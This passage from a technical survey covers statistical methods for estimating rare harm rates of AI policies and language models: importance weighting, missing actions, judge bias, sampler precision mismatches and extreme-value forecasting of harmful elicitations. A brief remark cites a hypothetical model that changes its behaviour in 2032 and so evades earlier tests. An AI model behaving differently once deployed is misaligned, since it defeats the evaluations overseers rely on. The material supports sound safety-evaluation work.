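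The method can also put an upper limit on the harm rate. The evaluator gives each harmless run a reward of 1 and each harmful run 0, then subtracts the lower limit on expected reward from 1. But the noise in the weights makes this upper limit useless when harm is rare. With the weights from the 20-step example, the ordinary weighted average still has a standard error of about 0.1 after 2 million runs.

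### The worst outcomes as well as the average

Two dosing policies with the same expected reward can differ greatly in how badly the worst-off patients do. Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, therefore estimate the whole distribution of rewards for one-step runs. For each threshold t, the estimated probability that the reward is at most t is

F̂(t) = average of w × 1[r ≤ t],

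where the bracket is 1 if the reward is at most t and 0 otherwise. Large weights can push the total above 1, in which case the researchers set it to 1. They also give a doubly robust version, which uses a model of how likely each action is to produce a reward of at most t.

The evaluator can use this curve to calculate the mean, the variance and the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward in the worst share α of runs. A single bound on the curve's largest error limits the error in all three at once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the curve is wrong by at most ε, the mean is wrong by at most ε and the conditional value at risk by at most ε/α. The bound doesn't limit the error in the value at risk, the threshold that separates the worst runs from the rest, because a tiny error in the curve can shift that threshold a long way.

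Estimating the tail takes many runs because any error in the curve is divided by α. For the worst 1% of runs, the curve must be accurate to 0.001 to guarantee that the tail estimate is off by at most 0.1. By the standard inequality for such curves, that takes about 1.8 million runs at 95% confidence, even if all of them come from the new policy. Weighted runs from another policy usually carry less information, so the same accuracy usually takes more of them.

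### Actions missing from the log

Reweighting can't recover the results of an action that the logging policy never took. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that has never prescribed a recently developed drug, so its records can't be used to reliably evaluate a policy that recommends the drug.

Suppose the new policy would give 30% of patients a drug that the recorded policy never gave, and that the drug works for 80% of them and seriously harms 2%. The weighted estimate of the success rate is then too low by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The estimated harm rate leaves out all of the drug's harm, which affects 0.6% of all patients. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.7 instead of 1. An evaluator who self-normalises the weights removes this sign and in effect assumes that patients who get the drug will do as well as the others.

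Recommender systems have a similar problem. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that these systems log clicks and views only for the items they showed. A missing click may mean the user never saw the item, so counting it as dislike biases the evaluation against items the old system rarely recommended.

Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, propose checking whether a log can support the evaluation before relying on the result. They train several reward models and measure how much the models' predictions differ for the actions the new policy would take. Disagreement suggests that more data would help. If the models all predict randomness in the reward, more informative measurements are needed instead. In their example of guidelines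 for allocating liver transplants, the check could identify patients for whom the estimate is unreliable. It can still miss a problem if all the models make the same wrong prediction about an untried treatment.

### Asking experts what would have happened

An expert can sometimes supply missing data by predicting the outcome of an action that the logging policy didn't take. Tang and Wiens show in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that adding these predictions to the log as extra runs biases the estimate even if every prediction is correct.

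In their example, half of patients always get a reward of 1 and half always get 0, whatever the treatment. Every policy therefore has an expected reward of 0.5. The log has one patient of each type, both given the same treatment. An expert correctly predicts that the first patient would also get a reward of 1 under the other treatment. If this prediction is added as a third run, the first type makes up two thirds of the data, so the estimate becomes 2/3.

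Tang and Wiens instead split each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the predictions, so that every patient still counts once. If experts predict every missing outcome and the weight is split equally between actions, the estimate for one patient is

π(a)r + Σ π(a′)g(a′),

where r is the recorded reward, the sum is over the actions not taken and g(a′) is the expert's prediction for action a′. This is unbiased if the predictions are correct on average. But suppose the logging policy chose evenly between two treatments and the experts overestimate every outcome by 0.1. Half of the information about each treatment comes from the experts, so the estimate is too high by 0.05 however many records there are.

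Mandyam and colleagues compared three ways of adding expert predictions to the doubly robust estimator: in the reward model, in the weighted correction, or in both. Using them only in the reward model keeps the estimate unbiased, because the recorded outcomes then correct the experts' mistakes. The other two ways don't, and in simulations of sepsis treatment and of an app that encourages exercise, their error grew in proportion to the bias in the predictions and could exceed the error from using no predictions. Random noise in the predictions mattered much less.

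They also tested the estimators on hospital records of patients given potassium through a drip. The logging policy was how clinicians treated patients without kidney disease, and the new policy was how they treated patients with it. The reward was 1 if the patient's potassium level was in the normal range two hours later. With 100 predictions, the version that used them only in the reward model had the smallest error, while Tang and Wiens's estimator had the largest. The predictions came from OpenAI's o1 model, so the test doesn't measure how accurate clinicians' predictions would be.

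The unbiased version can't correct the experts' predictions for actions missing from the log, which is where those predictions are needed most. If the experts overestimate the never-prescribed drug's success rate by 0.2, and the new policy gives it to 30% of patients, the estimate is too high by 0.06.

### Comparing estimators on language-model agents

Liu and colleagues compared six estimators on logs from language-model agents. In five of the six tests, the estimators ranked five versions of a new agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, respectively. In the sixth, they ranked ten versions made from two agents. The researchers scored how well each ranking matched the agents' actual performance, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

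Their own method, ADWM, is a simulator learned from the logs. At each step, the new agent chooses an action and a diffusion model (a generative model that gradually turns noise into data) produces the next observation.

| Estimator | Average rank correlation | Range over the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Self-normalised trajectory weights | 0.48 | 0 to 0.97 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.82 |
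| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 to 0 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 to 0.40 |
| Trajectory weights | −0.61 | −0.90 to 0.21 |

The order of the methods changed from test to test. Fitted Q evaluation came first on one version of the household tasks, and self-normalised weights came first on a set of science tasks. The researchers attribute some of the high scores for self-normalised weights to ties between weights too small for the computer to represent. With only five agents, a random ranking scores 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and ADWM's 95% interval on one household test ran from −0.91 to 1. Ranking diluted versions of the same agent is also easier than comparing agents that fail in different ways. A correct ranking also doesn't mean the estimated rewards are accurate.

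Bhargava and colleagues also found that the best estimator depends on the setting. They used 500 prompts with seven responses each. Phi3 was the logging policy, and the new policies were mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3. The reward was the chance that people would prefer a policy's first response to the others on a short list. For lists of two responses, the direct method worked well because most pairs were so evenly matched that always predicting 0.5 was nearly right. For longer lists, the best method calculated weights for the set of responses on the list and ignored their order. Ordinary weights did worst at every list length.

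### Reusing people's grades of an older model

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models differ from the usual case because running the new policy is cheap but grading its answers is expensive. An evaluator can collect thousands of answers from a new model and have a cheap judge score them all, but may have human grades only for an older model's answers. The judge can rank the models in the wrong order if its bias differs between them, for example because it overrates flattering answers and one model gives more of them.

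Prediction-powered inference can't correct for this difference, because the human grades cover only the older model. The doubly robust estimator weights the judge's errors on the older model's answers by the ratio of the probabilities the two models give each answer. For long answers, nearly all these ratios are close to zero, so the correction almost disappears. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) weights the graded answers by similarity of meaning instead.

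They convert each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They then choose the weights that minimise the total distance between the weighted graded answers and the new model's answers. Without the smoothing they add to speed up the calculation, this would match each new answer to the nearest graded one, and a graded answer's weight would be the share of new answers matched to it.

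On Chatbot Arena, the method estimated how often people prefer GPT-4's answers to other models', using a majority vote of small models as the judge. Its average error was 0.029, compared with 0.124 for prediction-powered inference and 0.130 for the doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust estimator had to use weights estimated by a classifier because the models' probabilities weren't available.

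The result depended heavily on the embedding. With a simple word-count embedding, the error rose to 0.114, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimator's 0.105. With another way of combining the judges, the same change reduced the error from 0.049 to 0.013. An evaluator without human grades for the new model could not tell directly which embedding was better.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the evaluator controls which pairs of models people compare. It divides each comparison by the known probability of choosing that pair and sets a separate weight for the judge on each pair. In simulations, this weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one.

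Matching by meaning works only if the judge makes similar errors on similar answers. Liu and colleagues warn that two texts that differ only in a negation can have nearly the same embedding but lead to very different results. Similarly, advice to take 50 milligrams of a drug may have nearly the same embedding as advice to take 5, so if the judge misses the overdose, the correction to its score could come from a graded answer that was safe.

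## When the probabilities are unknown or cannot be computed

Evaluators often lack the probabilities that importance weights require, as in the test that reused human grades from Chatbot Arena. Either number in the weight p(x)/q(x) may be unknown, impractical to compute, or slightly wrong. The evaluator's options depend on which number has the problem and what the problem is.

### Requests with no known probability

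A company that runs an assistant may have a log of a million requests but no formula for the probability that a user will send a particular one. The evaluator can still sample directly by drawing requests from the log. Importance sampling is also possible if the proposal only changes how often the evaluator picks each logged request, as in the tests of the simulated humanoid. If the evaluator accepts request x with probability g(x), the weight is Z/g(x), where Z is the average of g over the log.

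Suppose 2% of the requests are about drug doses. The evaluator accepts all of these and 1% of the others, so Z is 0.0298. Dose requests then make up 67% of the test and each has a weight of 0.0298, while each of the other requests has a weight of 2.98.

This method can't produce a request that isn't in the log. A log of a million requests has a 90% chance of missing a kind of request that occurs once in 10 million. A red team can write such requests and give them known probabilities under q, but computing the weight also requires p, the rate at which users will send them. A language model trained on the log could estimate p, but the estimated harm would then be for the requests that model would write. If the model gives a dangerous request a tenth of its true probability, the estimated harm from that request will also be a tenth of the true value, and the test runs won't reveal the error.

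### Interfaces that return only text

Some companies let outsiders send requests to a model and read its answers, but don't reveal the probabilities. The evaluator can still apply importance sampling to the requests. If π(a|x) is the model's probability of giving answer a to request x, the weight is

p(x)π(a|x)/(q(x)π(a|x)) = p(x)/q(x),

so the unknown probability cancels.

The evaluator can't sample answers from a more harmful model, as Angell and colleagues do, because weighting each answer requires its probability under the original model.

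For short answers, the evaluator can estimate the probabilities by counting. If a model picks option B in 300 of 1,000 tries, the probability of B is about 0.3. Counting doesn't work for long answers because they almost never repeat.

### Why estimated probabilities can beat true ones

When logged decisions have only a few possible actions, weights based on action counts can be better than weights based on the true probabilities. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021) explain why in *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*.

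Suppose a logging policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and a new policy would pick the first one 90% of the time. The first action always earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, so the new policy's expected reward is 0.9. In a log of 100 runs, the first action appears 60 times. Its true weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives an estimate of 60 × 1.8/100 = 1.08, more than the largest possible reward. If the evaluator divides by the observed frequency of 0.6 instead, the weight is 1.5 and the estimate is exactly 0.9.

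By chance, the logging policy may take an action more or less often in a log than its true probability implies. Dividing by the observed frequency instead of the true probability corrects for this difference. The same correction works when the evaluator runs the policy directly. In one of Hanna and colleagues' examples, a policy has a 40% probability of moving down but does so in only 30% of the recorded steps. A plain average gives moving down a weight of 0.3, and the correction restores it to 0.4.

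Random rewards still add noise. In the earlier example where the first action succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%, using observed frequencies reduces the variance per logged run from 0.73 to about 0.26 in a large log. The doubly robust estimator had the same variance but needed a correct reward model. Hanna and colleagues prove that, in large samples, estimated probabilities never give a higher variance than true ones, for single actions or whole runs. Their result relies on the same assumptions about the log as ordinary weighting.

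Counting fails when every logged outcome is different, as with long answers from a language model. Each answer then has an observed frequency of 1/n and a weight of n times p(x), its probability under the new model. The estimated harm rate becomes the sum of p(x) over the harmful answers in the log. This sum is a valid lower limit on the true harm rate, but for answers of 500 tokens it is practically zero. An evaluator can fit a model of the logging policy instead of counting, but the estimate then depends on how well that model fits.

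### Generators without a density

Some generators are easy to sample from but don't give the density of their outputs. A generative adversarial network turns random noise into an output, such as an image, in one pass. To compute the density of that output, the evaluator would have to find all the noise that produces it and measure how much the network stretches or compresses the space there. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the output, the outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no ordinary density. A diffusion policy controls a robot by refining random noise into an action over many steps. The density of that action is also hard to compute, because it is an integral over every path from noise to the action.

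The noise usually has a known density, such as a standard normal. An evaluator who can set the noise can therefore treat it as the run x, draw it from a proposal and calculate the exact weight without knowing the density of the action. If a diffusion policy adds fresh noise at each step, the weight is the product of the density ratios for all the steps.

Shifting the noise variables and reweighting the runs doesn't work on a sealed product whose random numbers the evaluator can't set. It can also give very uneven weights when there are many noise variables. For example, shifting 100 independent normal variables by 0.3 standard deviations each gives an average squared weight of e⁹, or about 8,100. The evaluator should therefore shift only the variables that affect the chance of harm.

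### Densities known up to a constant

Some models give each outcome a score s(x) and define its probability as exp(s(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s(x)) over all outcomes. The score is easy to compute, but Z usually isn't. Self-normalised weights cancel Z, but they work badly when nearly every run from the proposal is harmful.

For rare harm, it is better to estimate two sums separately, because

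c = (sum of exp(s(x)) over harmful outcomes)/(sum of exp(s(x)) over all outcomes).

The evaluator can estimate the first sum with a proposal that concentrates on harm and the second with one that covers ordinary outcomes. If the relative standard errors of the two sums are 15% and 5%, that of the ratio is about √(0.15² + 0.05²), or 16%.

### One answer, many chains of reasoning

A language model gives an exact probability for every sequence of tokens, but an evaluator usually cares about what an answer means. The advice to take 50 milligrams of a drug can appear in thousands of wordings. If the model reasons before answering, even a single wording can follow many different chains of reasoning. Let z be the reasoning and a the answer. The probability of the answer is

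p(a) = Σ p(z)p(a|z),

where the sum is over every possible chain. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes this sum as computationally intractable. The evaluator can't simply turn the reasoning off and read the answer's probability either, because, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out, that is a different number.

An evaluator can estimate the sum by sampling chains of reasoning and averaging p(a|z) over them. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses this idea to favour answers that many chains support, which improves results in mathematics and coding. The estimate is less useful for rare harm. If a harmful answer follows from only one chain in 10,000, a sample of 100 chains has a 99% chance of missing it.

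Fortunately, the evaluator doesn't need the sum to estimate the harm rate. If harm depends only on the answer, weighting the whole chain gives

E_q[h(a)p(z, a)/q(z, a)] = Σ p(z, a)h(a) = Σ p(a)h(a) = c.

The middle sum runs over all pairs of reasoning and answer, and adding the terms that share an answer gives the next sum. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and every weight is a product of known token probabilities.

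The drawback is a higher variance. Among runs from q that end in the same answer, the average whole-chain weight is

Σ q(z|a)p(z, a)/q(z, a) = p(a)/q(a),

which is the weight of the answer alone. Whole-chain weights therefore equal the answer weights on average, plus noise from the reasoning. Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove this for logged decisions and show that the extra variance is exactly

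E_q[h(a)² Var(w|a)]/n,

where w is the whole-chain weight. This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the chains that lead to the same harmful answer have equal weights. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves a similar result for sequences of actions.

Suppose there is one harmful answer, with a probability of 0.0001 in ordinary use, and two kinds of reasoning lead to it equally often. The proposal produces the answer half the time, but nearly always through the first kind of reasoning.

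| | First kind of reasoning | Second kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in ordinary use | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Whole-chain weight | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Weight of the answer alone | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

After 500 runs, the relative standard error is 4.5% with answer weights and 22% with whole-chain weights.

The gap can be far larger with long reasoning. If the log ratios of the tokens vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum over 5,000 tokens has a variance of 12.5, and the average squared weight is about e^12.5, or 270,000.

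Taufiq and colleagues avoid some of this noise by training a model to predict the whole-chain weight from the outcome alone. This can help when the outcome is a graded score. But for a yes-or-no harm label, the best prediction is the average weight of the harmful runs. If the evaluator calculates that average from the same runs, the estimate is identical to the whole-chain estimate. Their guarantee of lower variance assumes that the outcome weights are known exactly.

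### Probabilities that are not the sampler's own

An evaluator may have a probability for every token and still get the weights wrong, because the software that generated the text used slightly different probabilities. The errors in log-probability add up across tokens. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the total error over 500 tokens is 5, which multiplies the weight by e⁵, or about 148. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √500 = 0.22, so a typical weight is off by about 25%.

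Cut-off rules produce errors in one direction. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. The sampler then divides each kept token's probability by the sum of the kept probabilities. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, found that this sum averaged 0.99 with k = 20 and p = 0.95. They note that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default returns the probabilities from before the cut-off. Each recorded probability is then about 1% too low, which makes the weight about 150 times too high for a 500-token answer from a proposal with this cut-off.

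Correct probabilities don't fully solve the problem, because the cut-off also makes some answers impossible. If the sampler removes 1% of the probability at every step, 99.3% of the 500-token answers that the full model would write contain at least one removed token. The support condition fails for those answers, so the weighted estimate leaves out any harm in them.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies used in training: applying the same cut-off when scoring, or generating text without one. For estimating harm, it is safest to use a proposal with no cut-off and score the target with whatever cut-off its users will get. Wang and colleagues surveyed training software and published methods and found an uncorrected mismatch in 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampling settings.

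Different software can cause a mismatch even without a cut-off. Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute training updates. The two programs round numbers at different points, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights.

The number format matters. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of those bits for precision. With a 4-billion-parameter model, *Relax* (2026) found an average absolute gap in log-probability of 0.0122 per token under BF16 and 0.0016 under FP16. These averages don't show the direction of the errors, which greatly affects the weight of a whole answer.

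| Error per token | 500 tokens, random signs | 500 tokens, same direction | 5,000 tokens, random signs | 5,000 tokens, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 (FP16) | factor of 1.04 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 1.12 | factor of 3,000 |
| 0.0122 (BF16) | factor of 1.3 | factor of 450 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 3 × 10²⁶ |

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured the gap for whole answers to competition mathematics problems, sampled without a cut-off. The gap grew with answer length under BF16 and was about 24 times smaller under FP16.

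Average gaps also hide extreme gaps on individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average gap but a largest gap near 1.0, which is enough for one token to change a weight by a factor of 2.7. In *ScaleRLT*, Lu, Ni and Li (2026) tested a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. Under BF16, the largest gap was 0.45 in tests of 96 tokens and 1.6 in a test of 4,096.

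The worst mismatches occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that gaps stayed close to zero in an ordinary model but were sometimes very large in a mixture-of-experts model. After training, the average squared ratio for a single token was above 20, compared with 1 for perfect agreement. Capping the ratios helped training, but capping them during evaluation lowers the estimate of harm.

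Some of these errors go in one direction. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that the weights of low-probability tokens fell steadily as a mixture-of-experts model was trained. This is worrying for harm estimates because a harmful answer from a mostly safe model tends to contain such tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much the mismatch matters in training. *Sampler Replay* (2026) finds that the ratio is nearly always 1 if the model's final layer uses 32-bit numbers, so correcting for the mismatch does not help. But Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching the final layer to 32-bit numbers did not prevent training from collapsing. In the zero-mismatch study, two training runs of a mixture-of-experts model differed only in the generating software. The reward eventually fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with the usual software,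 but reached 0.753 with software that matched exactly.

Errors in the probability ratios are a greater concern for evaluators than for trainers, because training methods usually weight each token separately and limit extreme ratios, while an unbiased harm estimate multiplies the ratios for the whole answer. Even if the ratio is 1 for nearly every token, the product over thousands of tokens can be far from 1.

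The most reliable remedy is to repeat the generator's computation when scoring. Lu and colleagues reproduced the original probabilities exactly in all 195 of their test configurations, but only by using the same low-level code, the same order of steps and the same grouping of requests. An evaluator can also measure the errors beforehand by generating answers with the target model and scoring them as if they came from a proposal. Every weight should then be 1, and an average log weight far from zero means that the errors tend to go in one direction.

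### Learning the ratio from samples

If an evaluator has samples from both distributions but no probabilities, a classifier can estimate the ratio. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of samples from p and q and trains the classifier to predict which distribution each one came from. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier gives a sample x a probability of

d(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

of having come from p, and rearranging gives

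p(x)/q(x) = d(x)/(1 − d(x)).

If d is 0.9, the ratio is 9. When the sample sizes differ, the evaluator multiplies the result by the number of samples from q divided by the number from p.

The method works well when the two distributions overlap. When they barely overlap, d is close to 0 or 1 for almost every sample, and small errors in d cause large errors in the ratio. Changing d from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the ratio from 999 to 9,999. For example, suppose p and q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 8. If the evaluator draws 1,000 samples from each, there is a 94% chance that all the samples from p are below 4 and all those from q are above it. Any sufficiently steep curve then separates them equally well, so the data barely constrain the ratio.

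Intermediate distributions can help when the two distributions are far apart. In this example, the evaluator could add normal distributions with means of 1 to 7 and train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. Neighbours overlap so much that even the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, and this overlap makes their ratio easy to learn. The log ratios for the eight pairs are 0.5 − x, 1.5 − x and so on up to 7.5 − x. They add up to 32 − 8x, the correct log ratio between the two original distributions.

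The classifiers' errors also add up. If each of the eight log ratios is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the final ratio is wrong by a factor of 2.2. The evaluator must also be able to sample from the intermediate distributions. For language models, one option is to use a series of altered models, each further from the original than the last.

When harm is rare, the classifier usually has no harmful samples from p to learn from. Suppose the harm rate under p is 0.0001 and half the runs from the proposal q are harmful. Among 1,000 samples from each distribution, about 500 from q are harmful, but there is a 90% chance that none from p are. If k of the samples from p are harmful, a classifier that uses only whether a run is harmful estimates the ratio for harmful runs as k/500. Multiplying this by the share of harmful runs under q gives k/1,000, which is the estimate from sampling p directly,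 so the samples from q have not improved it.

### What samples alone can't supply

A better classifier cannot fix this. Two target distributions could be identical except that one gives a probability of one in a million to a harmful outcome and the other gives that probability to a harmless one. If an evaluator draws 1,000 samples, the chance that none falls in the part that differs is (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. The samples and every estimate based on them are then the same for both targets, even though one harm rate is zero and the other is one in a million.

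Samples from a proposal don't help, because they don't depend on which target is the real one. Even if the proposal produces the harmful outcome in every run, the evaluator doesn't know how much weight to give it. The evaluator needs about 3 million samples from the target to have a 95% chance of seeing a difference between the targets, as many as direct sampling takes to see the harm.

An evaluator who can compute p(x) can distinguish the two targets using a single harmful run, because p(x) is zero under one and positive under the other. Importance sampling therefore helps with rare events because the evaluator knows the density, or at least the ratio, where harm occurs. An evaluator who knows neither has to make assumptions about them.

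If the real distributions are not arbitrary, a smooth model can work very well at extending the ratio from regions with many samples to regions with none. In the earlier example with harm above 4, where p and q are normal distributions with means of 0 and 4, the true log ratio is a straight line, 8 − 4x. If the evaluator draws 1,000 samples from each distribution and fits a straight line, the estimated harm rate is typically within about a factor of two of the true value, 0.000032, even though there is only a 3% chance that the samples from p contain any harm.

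The method works here because the log ratio is a straight line even above 4, where there are almost no samples from p. If the target also had a small cluster of outcomes above 4, with a total probability of one in 10,000, the true harm rate would be about four times as high. But there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 samples from p came from the cluster, and the evaluator would then fit the same line and get the same estimate.

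Angell and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they predict average and worst-case harm on untested requests. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They report accurate predictions, which is evidence that the risks in their data follow a regular pattern. But Hilton's hypothetical model that changes its behaviour in 2032 would break such a pattern, and samples from before that year couldn't reveal the change.

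To rely on a smooth model, the evaluator therefore needs evidence about the harmful region itself. This could be harmful runs from the target that were not used to fit the model, or knowledge of how the policy works that rules out a sudden change. A good fit to ordinary runs is not enough, because models with and without the cluster fit those runs equally well.

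## From a test estimate to a statement about deployment

An estimated harm rate describes a single run, but a company deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know about all the runs to come. If the harm rate is c and the company expects N runs, the expected number of harmful ones is cN. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − c)^N.

At a harm rate of one in a million, a million runs produce one harmful answer on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but approximate this probability by cN, the harm rate times the number of runs, which gives 1. The approximation is accurate only when cN is well below 1.

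The expected total doesn't depend on whether the runs are independent, but the chance of any harm does. If harmful answers come in bursts of 100, perhaps because users copy a prompt from one another, the average is still one per million runs, but the chance of any harm falls to about 1%, and when harm does occur there are 100 cases.

A policy that causes no harm in testing may still cause many harms in deployment. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean runs are compatible with a harm rate of 0.03%, or about 300 harmful answers in a deployment of a million. Lowering the upper limit on the expected total to one harmful answer requires 3 million clean runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of any harm is below 5% requires about 58 million, which is 58 times the size of the deployment.

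A Bayesian evaluator can calculate the chance that the next million runs will all be clean, but the answer depends mostly on the prior. After 10,000 clean runs, a uniform prior gives 1%. A beta prior with parameters 0.1 and 1, which puts more weight on very low harm rates, gives 63%.

### Severity without a limit

Totals are harder to predict when harmful runs differ in severity. Suppose one run in a million causes 10 million dollars of damage and all others cause none. The expected damage is 10 dollars per run, but 1,000 test runs have a 99.9% chance of missing the event and giving an average of zero. If the event does appear, the average is at least 10,000 dollars, which is 1,000 times the true value.

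An upper limit on the expected damage requires some assumption about how bad a run can be. Bahadur and Savage proved this in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). We can change any distribution of damage so that a run has a small extra probability ε of causing damage M. A test of n runs has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ of looking exactly as it would have without the change, yet the expected damage is now at least εM. If ε is one in a billion, 1,000 runs will almost never reveal the change. If M is $1 trillion, the expected damage is at least $1,000 per run, and if M is a thousand times larger, it is at least $1 million.

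A valid upper limit must allow for all these possibilities on the same data. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and M arbitrarily large, a 95% upper limit that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must be infinite at least 95% of the time. Knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help, because it is finite in all of these cases. The evaluator needs a specific number that the damage or its variance can't exceed.

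| Quantity reported after 1,000 runs with no damage | 95% upper limit | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that cause any damage | 0.3% | 0.0001% |
| Expected damage, counting at most 1,000 dollars per run | 3 dollars | 0.001 dollars |
| Expected damage, if its standard deviation is at most 10,000 dollars | about 1,400 dollars | 10 dollars |
| Expected damage, if no run can exceed 10 million dollars | 30,000 dollars | 10 dollars |
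| Expected damage, with no assumption | none | 10 dollars |

The limit in the third row comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It is tighter than the limit in the fourth row, but it requires the standard deviation, which an evaluator is unlikely to know because it depends almost entirely on the event that the test missed.

Analysts usually estimate a different quantity instead. They may cap the loss, as in the second row, and state that the figure excludes anything above the cap. Or they may report the rate and severity of damage separately. They use the test to bound the rate, and experts judge how severe the damage could be from what the policy has access to. Tail averages, such as the average damage in the worst 1% of runs, give severe outcomes more weight, but they require a bound on the damage just as the mean does. In this example, the rare event adds 1,000 dollars to that average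 and is just as likely to be missing from the test.

A cap on the loss is more convincing if something enforces it, such as a spending limit on an agent's account. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can act or abstain. Acting earns a reward of at most 1 but can cause unlimited losses, while abstaining always earns 0. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the inputs' average distance from familiar ones is infinite, a learner that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, which limits the loss from any one action. This assumes that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, with a known limit on how fast the losses can grow.

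### Forecasting the worst request

The rule of three uses only the fact that no run was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from such a test by measuring how close each request came to causing harm. A request's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous substance. A request that has never produced such an answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

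The method then works as follows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test requests.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score can be any number, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests with a score above ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. This is the score that one request in n should exceed. Convert it back into a probability.

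The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast.

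| n | Score that one request in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 0.065 |

The line also gives a forecast for the whole deployment. If each of 100,000 requests gets one answer, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is about 10%, even though the worst request typically has an elicitation probability of only about 2%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the combined risk can be high even when no single request is very risky.

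Small errors in the slope change the estimate a lot. If the true line beyond the last measured point is a quarter steeper than the fitted one, the probability for one request in a million is about 3% instead of 6.5%, and if it is a quarter shallower, the probability is about 16%. A slope fitted to ten points can easily be that far off.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal.

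| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given elicitation probability had a smaller average error, about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method.

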